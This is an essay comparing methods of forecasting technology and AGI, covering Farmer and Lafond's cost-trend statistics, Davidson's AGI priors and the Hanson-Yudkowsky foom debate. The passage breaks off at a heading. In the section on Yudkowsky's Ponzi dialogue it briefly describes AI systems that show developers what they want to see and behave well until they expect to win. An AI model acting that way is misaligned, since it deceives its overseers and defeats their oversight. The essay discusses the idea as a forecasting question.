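In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) report the fullest test of the rule that cost trends continue. They wanted to forecast the probability of every possible future cost and then check whether those probabilities were right.

The study started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 dropped include crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. This selection used each technology's whole record, which a forecaster in, say, 1970 could not have seen. The test therefore measures how well trends continue among technologies that turned out to improve, and it may make the rule look better than it is. About three quarters of the 53 are chemicals, and many of their figures come from a single 1972 book. Most of the data come from the database used in the other two studies,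 so the three studies do not independently confirm one another.

Farmer and Lafond modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. If y now stands for that logarithm, then

this year's y = last year's y + μ + a random shock.

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs are falling. The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation K is the technology's volatility. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage pushes the cost up by 20 percent, the forecaster projects from the new, higher cost. A forecaster who fitted a trend line to the data would expect the cost to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the trend line on average, especially over short horizons.

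To forecast τ years ahead, they took the latest value of y and added τ times the estimated drift. The error in such a forecast has two sources. The first is the future shocks. There will be τ of them, each with variance K², so together they contribute τK². The second is the drift, which the forecaster has to estimate from a limited record. With m past yearly changes, the variance of the estimate is K²/m. The forecaster then multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². The past shocks that distort the estimate are independent of the future ones, so the two variances add:

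error variance = K² (τ + τ²/m).

The first term grows in proportion to the horizon, and the second grows with the square of the horizon. Once the horizon is longer than the record, most of the expected error comes from not knowing the true trend.

To test this formula, Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift and volatility from only five yearly changes at a time, at every possible date in every record. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Forecast errors are larger for volatile technologies, so they divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility before pooling the results. Many of the forecasts overlap, which makes their errors far from independent. To account for this, they simulated thousands of datasets with records of the same lengths as the real ones, ran the same procedure on each, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

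The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next, so the shocks add up to larger errors than independent ones would. Some autocorrelation is expected because many of the yearly figures are averages over the year. In the extended model, each yearly change includes a new shock plus a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. With θ = 0.63 for every technology, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly all horizons. The spread of the errors also fitted the predicted Student t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal distribution because the forecaster has to estimate the volatility too.

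Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones, so the match is not an independent test of that value. Their direct estimates from the individual cost records averaged only 0.25, and their tests rejected 0.25. The records are so short that these direct estimates are poor, and Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. It seems quite possible that 0.63 partly makes up for something the model leaves out, such as changes in the underlying trend. It would still be a useful correction to the width of the forecast, but it would be a mistake to read it as a fact about how shocks spread through an industry.

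The fit is still impressive. One number, shared by all 53 technologies, was enough to make the predicted errors match the observed ones across twenty different horizons, which was not guaranteed. Errors also shrank as Farmer and Lafond used longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes they report in detail. This is what one would expect if the trends were fairly stable, and it suggests that a forecaster should normally use the whole record, not just the last few years.

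The one sign of bias was that costs tended to end up higher than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years, meaning that progress was slightly slower than the earlier trend. The effect is small, and few of the records are long enough to test such horizons. But it is a reason to adjust long-range forecasts slightly towards slower progress, at least for technologies like these. Computing may be an exception, since Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

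Farmer and Lafond also found that faster trends were noisier. A technology whose cost fell at a rate of 0.10 a year had a typical volatility of about 0.10, and one whose cost fell at 0.50 had a typical volatility of about 0.40. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance. People using rules of thumb are most tempted to extrapolate the steepest curves, but forecasts from those curves need the widest ranges.

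### A forecast ten years ahead

To see what the formula adds, suppose a component's cost has had a drift of −0.10 a year and a volatility of 0.15, the values Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar modules. A forecaster has data on ten past yearly changes and wants to predict the cost in ten years.

The central forecast is e^(−1), or 37 percent of today's cost. Someone who says "the cost will keep falling at its usual rate" reaches the same figure and stops there. Ignoring autocorrelation, the error variance is

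0.15² × (10 + 10²/10) = 0.0225 × 20 = 0.45,

and its square root is about 0.67. One standard deviation either way gives a range from e^(−1.67) to e^(−0.33), or from about 19 to 72 percent of today's cost. The actual cost should fall within that range about two times in three. There is also a 7 percent chance that the component will be more expensive in ten years than it is today.

Half of the variance comes from future shocks and half from uncertainty about the drift. With 40 past changes instead of ten, the bracket would shrink from 20 to 12.5 and the range would narrow to between 22 and 63 percent. More past data could not bring the bracket below 10, because future shocks alone contribute 10.

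Allowing for autocorrelation makes the range wider. Farmer and Lafond replace the bracket with

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

With θ = 0.63 this comes to about 35 instead of 20, so the variance is about 0.80. The range is now 15 to 90 percent of today's cost, and the chance of an increase is 13 percent. These figures treat the volatility as known. Estimating it from ten changes would widen the range a bit more.

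A tested version of "cost trends continue" gives a central forecast of 37 percent, with a range that runs from a very large fall to almost none. Whether the width of that range matters depends on the decision. A firm that will profit at any cost below 95 percent of today's can probably go ahead, but one that needs the cost to halve is taking a serious gamble, which it couldn't see from the rule of thumb alone.

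Farmer and Lafond used the full model to forecast the price of solar modules from 33 yearly changes. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10 percent a year from its 2013 level of 82 cents a watt, but gave a chance of about 5 percent that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. They also compared solar with a hypothetical rival technology that started at a third of the price and was not improving. In their central forecast, solar becomes cheaper than the rival after about 11 years. A rule of thumb can give that date, but with the model they could also calculate the probability that solar would already be cheaper after five years, or still more expensive after twenty.

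### When there is no series

A forecaster can't estimate a drift for something that has never existed. The main attempt to model such a case formally is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson estimated the probability that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. The only record he used was that researchers had been trying since 1956 and had not succeeded by the end of 2020. He deliberately left out any judgement about how close they were.

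Laplace's rule, applied to 64 years of failure to build AGI, gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20 percent by 2036. Davidson thought this was far too high because of the probability the rule starts from. Someone who had used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance in the first ten. The answer also depends on the length of each trial. With monthly instead of yearly trials, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99 percent.

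Davidson's solution was to choose the first-trial probability himself. Call it 1/N. In the version of the model he preferred, the chance of success in the next year after n years of failure is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success at some point in the next k years is

k / (N + n + k − 1).

For AGI by 2036, with n = 64 and k = 16, the probability is 16/(N + 79). Laplace's rule is the special case N = 2. Davidson's central choice was N = 300, which gives 16/379, or about 4 percent.

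Davidson based the 300 on four reference classes. He found the first, ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, the most informative. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then allowed for the failures that the list omitted. His conservative estimate from this class was 1/300 and his optimistic one was 1/50. The second class was the ambitious technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020. If each had a high chance of success, the world would soon be full of transformative inventions, so he inferred that the figure should be below 1/100. The third was past developments that transformed work and society. These are rare, so he inferred that the figure should be below 1/130. The fourth was famous mathematical conjectures, of which about one in 170 is solved each year. It had the best data but the least obvious connection with AGI.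 Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak, and he combined them by judgement into a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

He also had to decide what counts as a trial. A year is the obvious unit, but AI research has grown quickly, and progress may depend on effort rather than time. So he also tried two other units, a 1 percent increase in the total years of work that AI researchers had ever done and a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Both inputs were growing fast, so many of these trials would occur before 2036. His probabilities of AGI by 2036 were as follows. The low, central and high columns correspond to yearly first-trial probabilities of 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100.

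| One trial is | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, rather than in 1956. The later start removes most of the failures from the record. This changes the answer a lot if one initially thought AGI was fairly easy, but hardly at all if one thought it was very hard. With yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/1000, the answer is 1.5 percent for either start date.

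The figures for computing power depend on further assumptions. Some come from rough estimates of the computation that brains and evolution have used. Others concern how much a developer would spend on the largest training run by 2036. Davidson tried $100 million and $100 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending had passed Davidson's lower figure within about two years.

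Davidson's overall estimate was a weighted mixture of such models, with some weight on AGI being impossible. It gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 percent. He acknowledged that he chose the weights by intuition.

### Does the formula hide the judgement?

The objection that Davidson has guessed, and that the mathematics makes his guess look like a finding, has some merit. In his central case, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/364, so the initial guess determines nearly all of the answer. Six more years without AGI would lower the chance to 1/370, regardless of what AI systems learned to do in the meantime. Evidence such as the growing length of the tasks they can complete affects the calculation only if it leads people to spend more on research or computing. Davidson lists this as a weakness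 of his approach and offers the result as a starting point for people to update on other evidence, but readers will tend to remember the 8 percent and forget the qualifications.

Some critics doubt that the central input means anything. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model as a sequence of trials, each of which either produces AGI or doesn't. A reader commenting on the copy posted to LessWrong, a discussion site, objected that AGI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the whole approach useless.

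Davidson has a reasonable answer to that criticism. He treats the model as a convenient way to describe uncertainty about the total effort required, not as a literal claim that research consists of independent trials. In the version he preferred, a first-trial probability of 1/300 amounts to an even chance of success within 299 years, and people can judge whether that is plausible without believing in a first trial. Someone who thinks 299 years is far too long, given what people knew in 1956, can use 100 years instead, which raises the result from 4 percent to 9 percent.

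The general reply to the charge that formality hides judgement is that a critic can change a model's inputs and recompute the forecast, as in the earlier example of the 20 technologies. Nobody can do that with "AGI probably won't arrive soon". The first-trial probability affects the forecast a great deal, and the start date matters much less unless that probability is high. People who disagree about the forecast can therefore find out what they disagree about, which is useful even if none of the inputs is well supported. This only helps readers who examine the inputs, though, and a casual reader may well be better off with "probably not" than with a figure that seems more scientific than it is.

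An open model also lets readers check its judgements for consistency. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a post that introduced Davidson's work on the EA Forum, pointed out that the same prior should work for other technologies in the same reference classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. Suppose ten such ambitious projects begin today. The expected number of successes within a decade is between one and two if the first-trial probability is 1/50, and about a third if it is 1/300. Anyone who finds the first figure implausibly high has a reason to reject 1/50 for AGI too, or to explain why AGI is easier than the others.

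Consistency is a weaker test than the one Farmer and Lafond applied. They compared their predicted errors with thousands of outcomes, and had to change the model when the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Davidson's model has not been tested this way. But someone could test his choice of 1/300 on other inventions, because it implies that about 18 percent of comparable projects that began in 1956 should have succeeded by 2020. That would require a list of what researchers were trying to build in 1956, including what they never managed to build. Davidson's 11 successes can't serve as that list, because he already knew how they had turned out.

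## Whether past patterns or causal understanding should guide forecasts of the unprecedented

Davidson drew all four of his reference classes from things people had already tried or achieved. A reader who thinks a machine able to do scientific research would be unlike any earlier invention can reject all four, and changing the first-trial probability won't answer that objection. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks on their shared blog about how to forecast something that new. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

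By Hanson's summary, he and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that long-run historical trends were suggestive but not strongly so. Their largest disagreement was about "foom", the possibility that a single AI improves itself and suddenly goes from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent. He attributed the gap to the concepts each used to think about the future and how much each relied on his own analysis.

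### Test near, apply far

Hanson called these concepts abstractions. An abstraction keeps some features of a thing and ignores the rest, and the right features to keep depend on the question. Someone working out how hard a hammer hits needs its length and the mass of its head, while someone deciding whether it would look good on a wall needs its texture and colour. A mask with the same texture and colour is a good guide to how the hammer would look on the wall but a poor guide to the effort of carrying it around. Either comparisons with history or causal analysis can work if it picks out the features that matter, so Hanson rejected the view that the first is shallow and the second deep.

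Hanson judged an abstraction by whether it had already proved useful where data are plentiful, a rule he summarised as "test near, apply far". Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He told them yes, but that anyone who doubted the markets should test them on topics with many similar forecasts over a short time and rival methods to compare. By the same rule, a physicist who invents a new kind of matter to explain the huge voids in distant space should first look for it, or try to make it, nearby.

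For machine intelligence, he thought the tested abstractions were those of growth economists. Foom is a claim about growth, since it describes a system whose output helps increase its own capacity. Economists have modelled that kind of feedback for decades and compared their models with real economies.

Hanson tested the idea on Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team built such tools, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of computer professionals. If a small group with a head start on self-improving tools can leave the rest of the world behind, Engelbart's group was a strong candidate. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools depend on thousands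 of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. He thought success depended on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, and that this was why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

### Hanson's growth modes

Earlier in 2008, Hanson had published a forecast in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, based on the longest series he could find. He divided human history into eras of roughly steady exponential growth, separated by abrupt changes of rate. He measured growth in the hunting era by population, which rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million over some 2 million years, and in the industrial era by world output.

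| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |

If another transition follows the same pattern, growth will speed up by a factor of between 60 and 250. Hanson concluded that the world economy would then double every week to every month. Dividing his 15-year doubling time by those factors gives a slightly slower result, a doubling every three weeks to three months. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he expected the economy to be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth.

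Hanson was much vaguer about the date. The hunting economy doubled nine times before farming replaced it, and the farming economy doubled seven times. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times by 2008, so on that comparison the next transition was overdue. He also considered a much earlier and more speculative era, when animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared. Using that era for comparison, he put the next transition around 2075.

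Hanson took his numbers from past growth, but those figures don't show what might cause such a change, so he used economic theory to identify a cause. Farming, energy and transport are each a small share of a rich economy, so even a very large improvement in one of them would add little to overall growth. Human labour, however, directly earns about two thirds of all income in rich countries. Machines that could do most mental work would remove the economy's main shortage, because factories can make machines faster than families can raise workers, and because computing costs fall faster than the economy grows. Hanson expected the first such machines to be emulations, which are computer models copied from scans of individual human brains.

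Hanson wasn't very confident that the series of growth modes would continue. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it didn't, Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half. *Foom Debate, Again*, his later restatement, described the past transitions as a "useful if weak data-driven prior". He argued against foom on the grounds that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but growth had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. He concluded that one more new factor, such as an AI's ability to redesign itself, was unlikely to cause another such speedup unless there was some special reason to think it more potent than the others.

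"Weak" is a fair description, because the table contains only two speed-ups. Even if the next one is exchangeable with them, the chance that it falls between 60 and 250 is only one in three, since it is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three. The two existing figures may also be less reliable than they look. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson quoted a report that many archaeologists now attribute apparent revolutions in prehistory to gaps in the record or to changing conditions. A reader of that post complained that "within a century or so" was hardly a prediction. If growth took off in 2130, Hanson would count as right, but most people would have forgotten what he said.

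### Choosing the cases takes a theory

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for some problems. If a problem resembles many earlier ones in its causes and people tend to be too optimistic about it, he thought they should predict from past results and ignore reasons why this time will be better, as Kahneman's textbook team should have done. If someone can predict every part of a system precisely, he thought they could calculate a result that nobody has ever seen, as engineers did for the path of the first moon rocket. But when the underlying causes themselves change, neither approach works, because forecasters can't calculate the answer and will only argue about which past cases count as similar. For those problems Yudkowsky recommended the "weak inside view", in which the forecaster thinks through the causes but draws only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the arguments lean heavily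 to one side.

Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law. In 2008, he wouldn't have bet against someone who simply extended the curve to 2015. But human engineers produce the progress that the curve records. If minds running a million times faster took over their work, extending the old curve would assume that the engineers' speed of thought makes no difference. Yudkowsky was confident that progress would speed up, although he would not say by how much, or whether the curve would stay exponential.

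The tests of Moore's law against Wright's law support part of this, since records from times of steady growth could not show which law would still hold after a change. Yudkowsky described the general problem as data underconstraining the abstraction. The same computing record fits the view that chips improve with time, with firms' spending on research and factories, or with the efforts of researchers who think at a fixed speed. These views lead to different predictions only when the spending or the speed of thought changes.

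Yudkowsky applied the same objection to growth economics. One well-known model treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, so that 100 ideas taken three at a time give 161,700 combinations, far more than anyone can explore. He pointed out that the model's forecasts depend only on there being more ideas than people to exploit them, so data that fit the model support that conclusion but not the claim that new ideas are combinations of old ones. Hanson asked whether this was supposed to show that the whole field was useless or that Yudkowsky's own abstractions were just as good. Yudkowsky replied that the theory might be fine, but that people who use an abstraction should know how tightly the data constrain it.

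Yudkowsky's deepest objection was to how cases were grouped. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, he contrasted two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to observe that Socrates is human and that other humans who drank hemlock died. The other is to work out from his biochemistry that a chemical in hemlock will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles. The second could work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Yudkowsky argued that the first also depends on causal knowledge, because people need some reason to think that being human, rather than Greek or bearded, makes someone vulnerable to hemlock. He thought that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the word "singularity" very nearly settled the argument before it started.

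If he had to compare self-improving AI with anything, Yudkowsky chose the origin of life. Before the first molecule copied itself, nothing in the universe had accumulated improvements by searching for them. No earlier trend would have led an observer to expect bacteria, let alone squirrels. But atoms still behaved as they always had, so a sufficiently clever observer might have worked out what a self-copying molecule would lead to. Yudkowsky admitted he wouldn't have guessed it himself.

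*The Outside View's Domain*, an earlier dialogue of his, allows for degrees of similarity. Someone who has watched many people sleep can be fairly sure that the next person will sleep for about eight hours, but should be less sure about a cat. This leaves room for a weak prior like Hanson's. The argument is then about how different AI is from farming and industry, which the growth figures can't settle.

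### Theories are easy to invent

Hanson replied that it is "easy, way too easy" to come up with new mechanisms, theories and abstractions. Someone who can invent concepts for a case that nobody has seen can make almost any outcome look natural. Economists had to develop their concepts on other problems, where colleagues and data could show them to be wrong, and without knowing what the results would imply about AI. Yudkowsky's central concept was "optimization", by which he meant the power of a process such as evolution or human thought to search for things that score well by some standard. It had no comparable history of use by other people, and Hanson thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show that it was useful.

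This is a strong point, and the forecasting contests give it some support. A complicated causal story has many adjustable parts, and a person can fit them to the few available facts without noticing how much freedom they had. The experts in Tetlock's study had plenty of causal understanding, but their forecasts were still less accurate than crude extrapolation.

Yudkowsky asked how Hanson's rule would have coped with the arrival of human intelligence. An observer restricted to abstractions that had already worked for other animals would have had to forecast cities and spacecraft from the behaviour of apes. Hanson conceded that some such observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. That is quite a large concession, since the event they were arguing about might be of the same kind. But the observers wouldn't necessarily have done better with untested ideas, because they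 might have been unable to forecast it by any method.

"Test near, apply far" is itself an induction, because its users assume that whatever made an abstraction work in the near cases also operates in the distant one. Lenat said heuristics need this continuity. Economists tested growth theory on economies in which humans did the research, and Yudkowsky doubted that those tests still count when machines do it. His own method had a different weakness. He tried to think of a historical case in which his sort of causal reasoning had clashed with surface extrapolation, to see which had been right, but he couldn't find one.

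### The Ponzi scheme

Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2024 with *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a dialogue about an investment fraud. The Spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated announces that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman got back 144 percent of their money after two years, a return of 20 percent a year, and that the next investors will get the same. The Spokesperson presents this prediction as purely empirical and claims that anyone who expects something else must rely on elaborate theories about Bankman's private motives and accounts.

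An Epistemologist replies that people have observed the past payments but not the future ones. Nor have they observed that if earlier investors received 144 percent, later ones will too. That claim needs an argument or theory to support it, so the Spokesperson also has a theory but has not stated it.

The Epistemologist then describes two causes that would produce the same record. Bankman may be investing the money well and returning it honestly, or he may be paying early investors with the deposits of later ones. Nobody can see which is true, so calling him honest is as much an inference as calling him scheming. The Epistemologist says that since both causes explain the payments, one has to ask which sort of person and which sort of business is more common.

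The payments may still be slight evidence that Bankman is honest. If an honest fund always pays and a fraud has a 90 percent chance of making each round of payments, five successful rounds multiply the odds of honesty by 1/0.9⁵, or about 1.7. Someone who began with a 1 percent chance that Bankman was honest should now put it at about 1.7 percent, which is still too low to justify investing. The payments may even be evidence of fraud, because very few honest funds can earn a steady 20 percent, as the Epistemologist later remarks.

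The Spokesperson asks whether the fraud will definitely collapse within two years. When the Epistemologist can't say, the Spokesperson calls the theory unfalsifiable. The reply uses a coin as an example. If one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads, a single toss can refute the second belief but not the first. That is no reason to assume that every coin always lands heads. A claim that is easy to refute is convenient, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

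A Scientist listening still feels that "the same as before" must involve fewer assumptions. The Epistemologist asks whether the returns will then continue to the end of the universe and beyond. The Scientist says no, because people should generalise only within the context of their observations, which doesn't include the aftermath of a nuclear war or a time when all the protons have decayed. But choosing the context takes a theory too. A troublemaker could say that all measurements of the electron's mass were made before 2025, so they are no evidence about later years. Similarly, the Epistemologist could say that Bankman made all the payments while he was still attracting money, so they are no evidence about what happens once he starts keeping it.

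Yudkowsky does see some merit in simply extending past patterns. It takes very little thought, which the Epistemologist calls a real virtue because all other knowledge rests on steps that simple. The electron has had the same mass every time anyone has measured it, it has no known parts, and physicists know of no argument that its mass will change, so the best forecast is that it will stay the same. Even for the fund, "another 144 percent" would be the right forecast for someone with no other data or knowledge of the world. Investors do have other knowledge, but the Spokesperson wants them to ignore it. The Epistemologist compares them to a turkey that gets a meal every day until the farmer kills it for Thanksgiving, a death it could have predicted if it had known about farms and holidays.

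The dialogue then applies this to AI. A character sketches five stages. The first systems are too simple to have plans of their own, later ones know what their developers want to see and show them that, and the last act because they expect to win. Good behaviour in the early stages would be poor evidence about the last one, since systems with different aims would behave well for as long as it suited them.

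A forecaster can reach the Epistemologist's verdict with a plain outside view, without a theory of Bankman's inner life. Most people who have offered strangers steady and spectacular returns have been crooks, so Bankman probably is one. But the forecaster has to compare Bankman's offer with similar offers by other people rather than with his own earlier payments, and that choice draws on knowledge of how fraud works. The example suggests that past patterns and causal understanding are less separate than the Spokesperson pretends. It doesn't show how much causal detail a forecaster should add after choosing the cases.

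The dialogue offers fairly little on that question. The Epistemologist agrees that there must be an art of knowing when to trust short arguments over long ones, but doesn't describe it. The only advice is to argue about how the world works and not let anyone end the discussion with a slogan. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued that way for weeks in 2008 and still disagreed.

### Two conditions for an outside view

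Near the end a heckler asks whether the outside view doesn't prove that people are sometimes better off not thinking. The Epistemologist accepts that this can happen, but only under two conditions:

- There is only one defensible choice of reference class.
- The new case is as similar to the cases in the class as those cases are to one another.

Holiday shopping meets both. This year's shopping differs from last year's, but no more than last year's differed from the year before.

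The first condition seems too strict. Fox could have compared the textbook with other curriculum projects, other books by several authors or other work for government ministries. All three classes are defensible, and if projects in all of them run years late, it doesn't matter which he picks. It would be more reasonable to require that the defensible classes give roughly the same forecast. Hanson's transitions would fail even this weaker condition, because they suggest that the next speed-up will spread its gains widely, whereas the origin of life, which Yudkowsky would choose, suggests that one lineage will take everything.

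The second condition is close to an everyday version of exchangeability. Oddly, a class of very different cases meets it more easily than a class of similar ones. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry are extremely unlike one another, so AI may well differ from them no more than they differ from each other. Hanson could therefore fairly claim to meet the condition, but he loses precision, because such a varied class is a poor guide to any single new member.

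When the first condition fails, the result is what Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing its favourite analogy and nobody examines how the new thing would work. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky accused him of treating the farming and industrial revolutions as the "one true analogy". Hanson denied this, saying that he preferred categories that a community of researchers had found useful and had never claimed that every other comparison was false.

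### Norton's material theory

John Norton's "material theory of induction", his 2003 reply to Hume's problem, offers a way to state what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. His standard example compares two arguments of the same form: "some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do", and "some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do". The first is a very good inference, even from a few samples, while the second is a bad one. The difference comes from a fact of chemistry, that samples of a pure element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. The form of the arguments and the number of samples can't explain the difference, since both could be the same.

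Norton concludes that local facts justify inductions in each domain, and that no universal rule, such as "the future resembles the past", does. This is close to what the Epistemologist says about electrons and investment funds. But Norton goes further than Yudkowsky by denying that probability theory applies everywhere. Yudkowsky still thinks it underlies all good reasoning about evidence.

On Norton's account, Hanson needs a fact that justifies inferring a third speed-up from two past ones, and "it has happened before" isn't enough. Hanson offers one candidate, that all three transitions seem to have come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. If that is true, and if machine intelligence would also speed up sharing, the induction has some support. Yudkowsky would need facts too, for example that an AI's gains in ability make its next gains easier to find. In 2008 he had general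 arguments for this but few measurements.

The fact that licenses a forecast need not describe a mechanism. Farmer and Lafond found that most of the 53 cost trends they studied carried on within a predictable range of error. That fact about technologies with falling costs gives a forecaster some licence to extend the trend of a 54th, even without knowing why its costs fall. So under Norton's theory, forecasters can rely on a pattern without a causal model if somebody has checked how widely the pattern holds. This is a problem for forecasters of unprecedented things, who may know what sort of fact they need but often have no way to find it out.

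### Whether evidence could count against the theory

Critics of Yudkowsky sometimes make a more careful version of the Spokesperson's complaint about falsifiability. In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems have strange drives that only happen to coincide with helpfulness under ordinary conditions. The essay objects that the evidence now available can't count against this theory, because misbehavior would be taken as a sign of the strange drives and good behavior would be explained by saying the drives are hidden.

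Probability theory makes this charge precise. If misbehaviour would make a theory more likely, then good behaviour has to make it less likely. Suppose someone gives the theory a probability of 50 percent and thinks a certain test would reveal misbehaviour 80 percent of the time if the theory is true and 40 percent of the time if it is false. Seeing misbehaviour should raise their probability to 67 percent, and not seeing it should lower it to 25 percent. They can avoid lowering it only by saying that the test is equally likely to reveal misbehaviour whether or not the theory is true, in which case misbehaviour doesn't support the theory either.

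Yudkowsky's coin example shows that a belief can be reasonable even if no single observation would refute it outright, but it doesn't justify counting the favourable observations and excusing the others. A believer can consistently say that today's systems are too weak for their good behaviour to reveal much, provided the believer discounts their bad behaviour similarly.

Barnett and his colleagues also argue from evidence. According to a reader who reviewed Yudkowsky's dialogue, their argument is that if AI systems had alien drives, their misbehaviour should mostly look alien, but most of it looks human, so the theory is probably wrong. The reader replies that an alien trying to persuade or threaten people would use human language, and that some of the recorded behaviour is quite strange. This is a dispute about which hidden cause better fits the observations, which is what the Epistemologist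 asked for. It also implies that evidence can bear on the theory, at least in the version that Barnett and his colleagues are testing.

That reader mainly complained that hardly anybody argues as the Spokesperson does. In 2024 the reader had looked for people who claimed that AI would be safe because it hadn't killed anyone yet, and found none. A later search turned up only a 2015 remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng meant that the danger was remote, not that it could never arise. Another reader disagreed and named the essay by Barnett and his colleagues as an example. This reader thought that people who end a conversation by calling a risk "hypothetical" are relying on the Spokesperson's intuition, even if they never state it.

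The first reader seems mostly right about explicit arguments. The Spokesperson is not a portrait of Hanson, who gave a mechanism for his forecast, drew on tested theory and allowed up to a 50% chance that his pattern would fail. The dialogue refutes the claim that extrapolation needs no theory, but it does not refute the view that simple, well-tested theories should usually get more weight than elaborate new ones.

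### The two men's own forecasts

If causal understanding is a good guide to unprecedented events, the people who rely on it should have made some successful forecasts. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed Yudkowsky's record in an EA Forum post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the likely result. In 2001 he thought his small team might build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also thought that AI progress since 2008 was evidence against Yudkowsky's side of the foom debate.

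These are bad misses, and they came from the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky recommends. But Garfinkel picked out particular forecasts and did not score everything Yudkowsky had predicted. The two clearest failures also involved dates, which Yudkowsky had stopped predicting by 2008. He told Hanson that he used to extrapolate Moore's law to the arrival of human-level hardware, had come to feel betrayed by it, and had made only qualitative predictions since. That may have been wise, but qualitative predictions are also much harder to show to be wrong.

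Hanson and Yudkowsky include a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky lists courses that AI might take. In one, programmers with only partial insight use huge amounts of hardware to push a system fairly smoothly towards average human ability, and the system can't do AI research of its own. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely and said that it would count against him to some degree if it happened. Progress since then has looked more like this than like a sudden leap by a small project, at least until AI systems began to help with AI research. His theory did rule out some outcomes, or nearly rule them out, and he deserves credit for writing them down.

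Hanson's record is mixed as well. He accepted the view of most older AI researchers that success by direct programming was many decades away, and guessed that brain emulation would come first, in about two to six decades. He based this guess on standard trends and expert opinion, as his method recommends. Engineers have since trained systems on data to write, program and do mathematics, while nobody has emulated a human brain.

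### What each side would have to show

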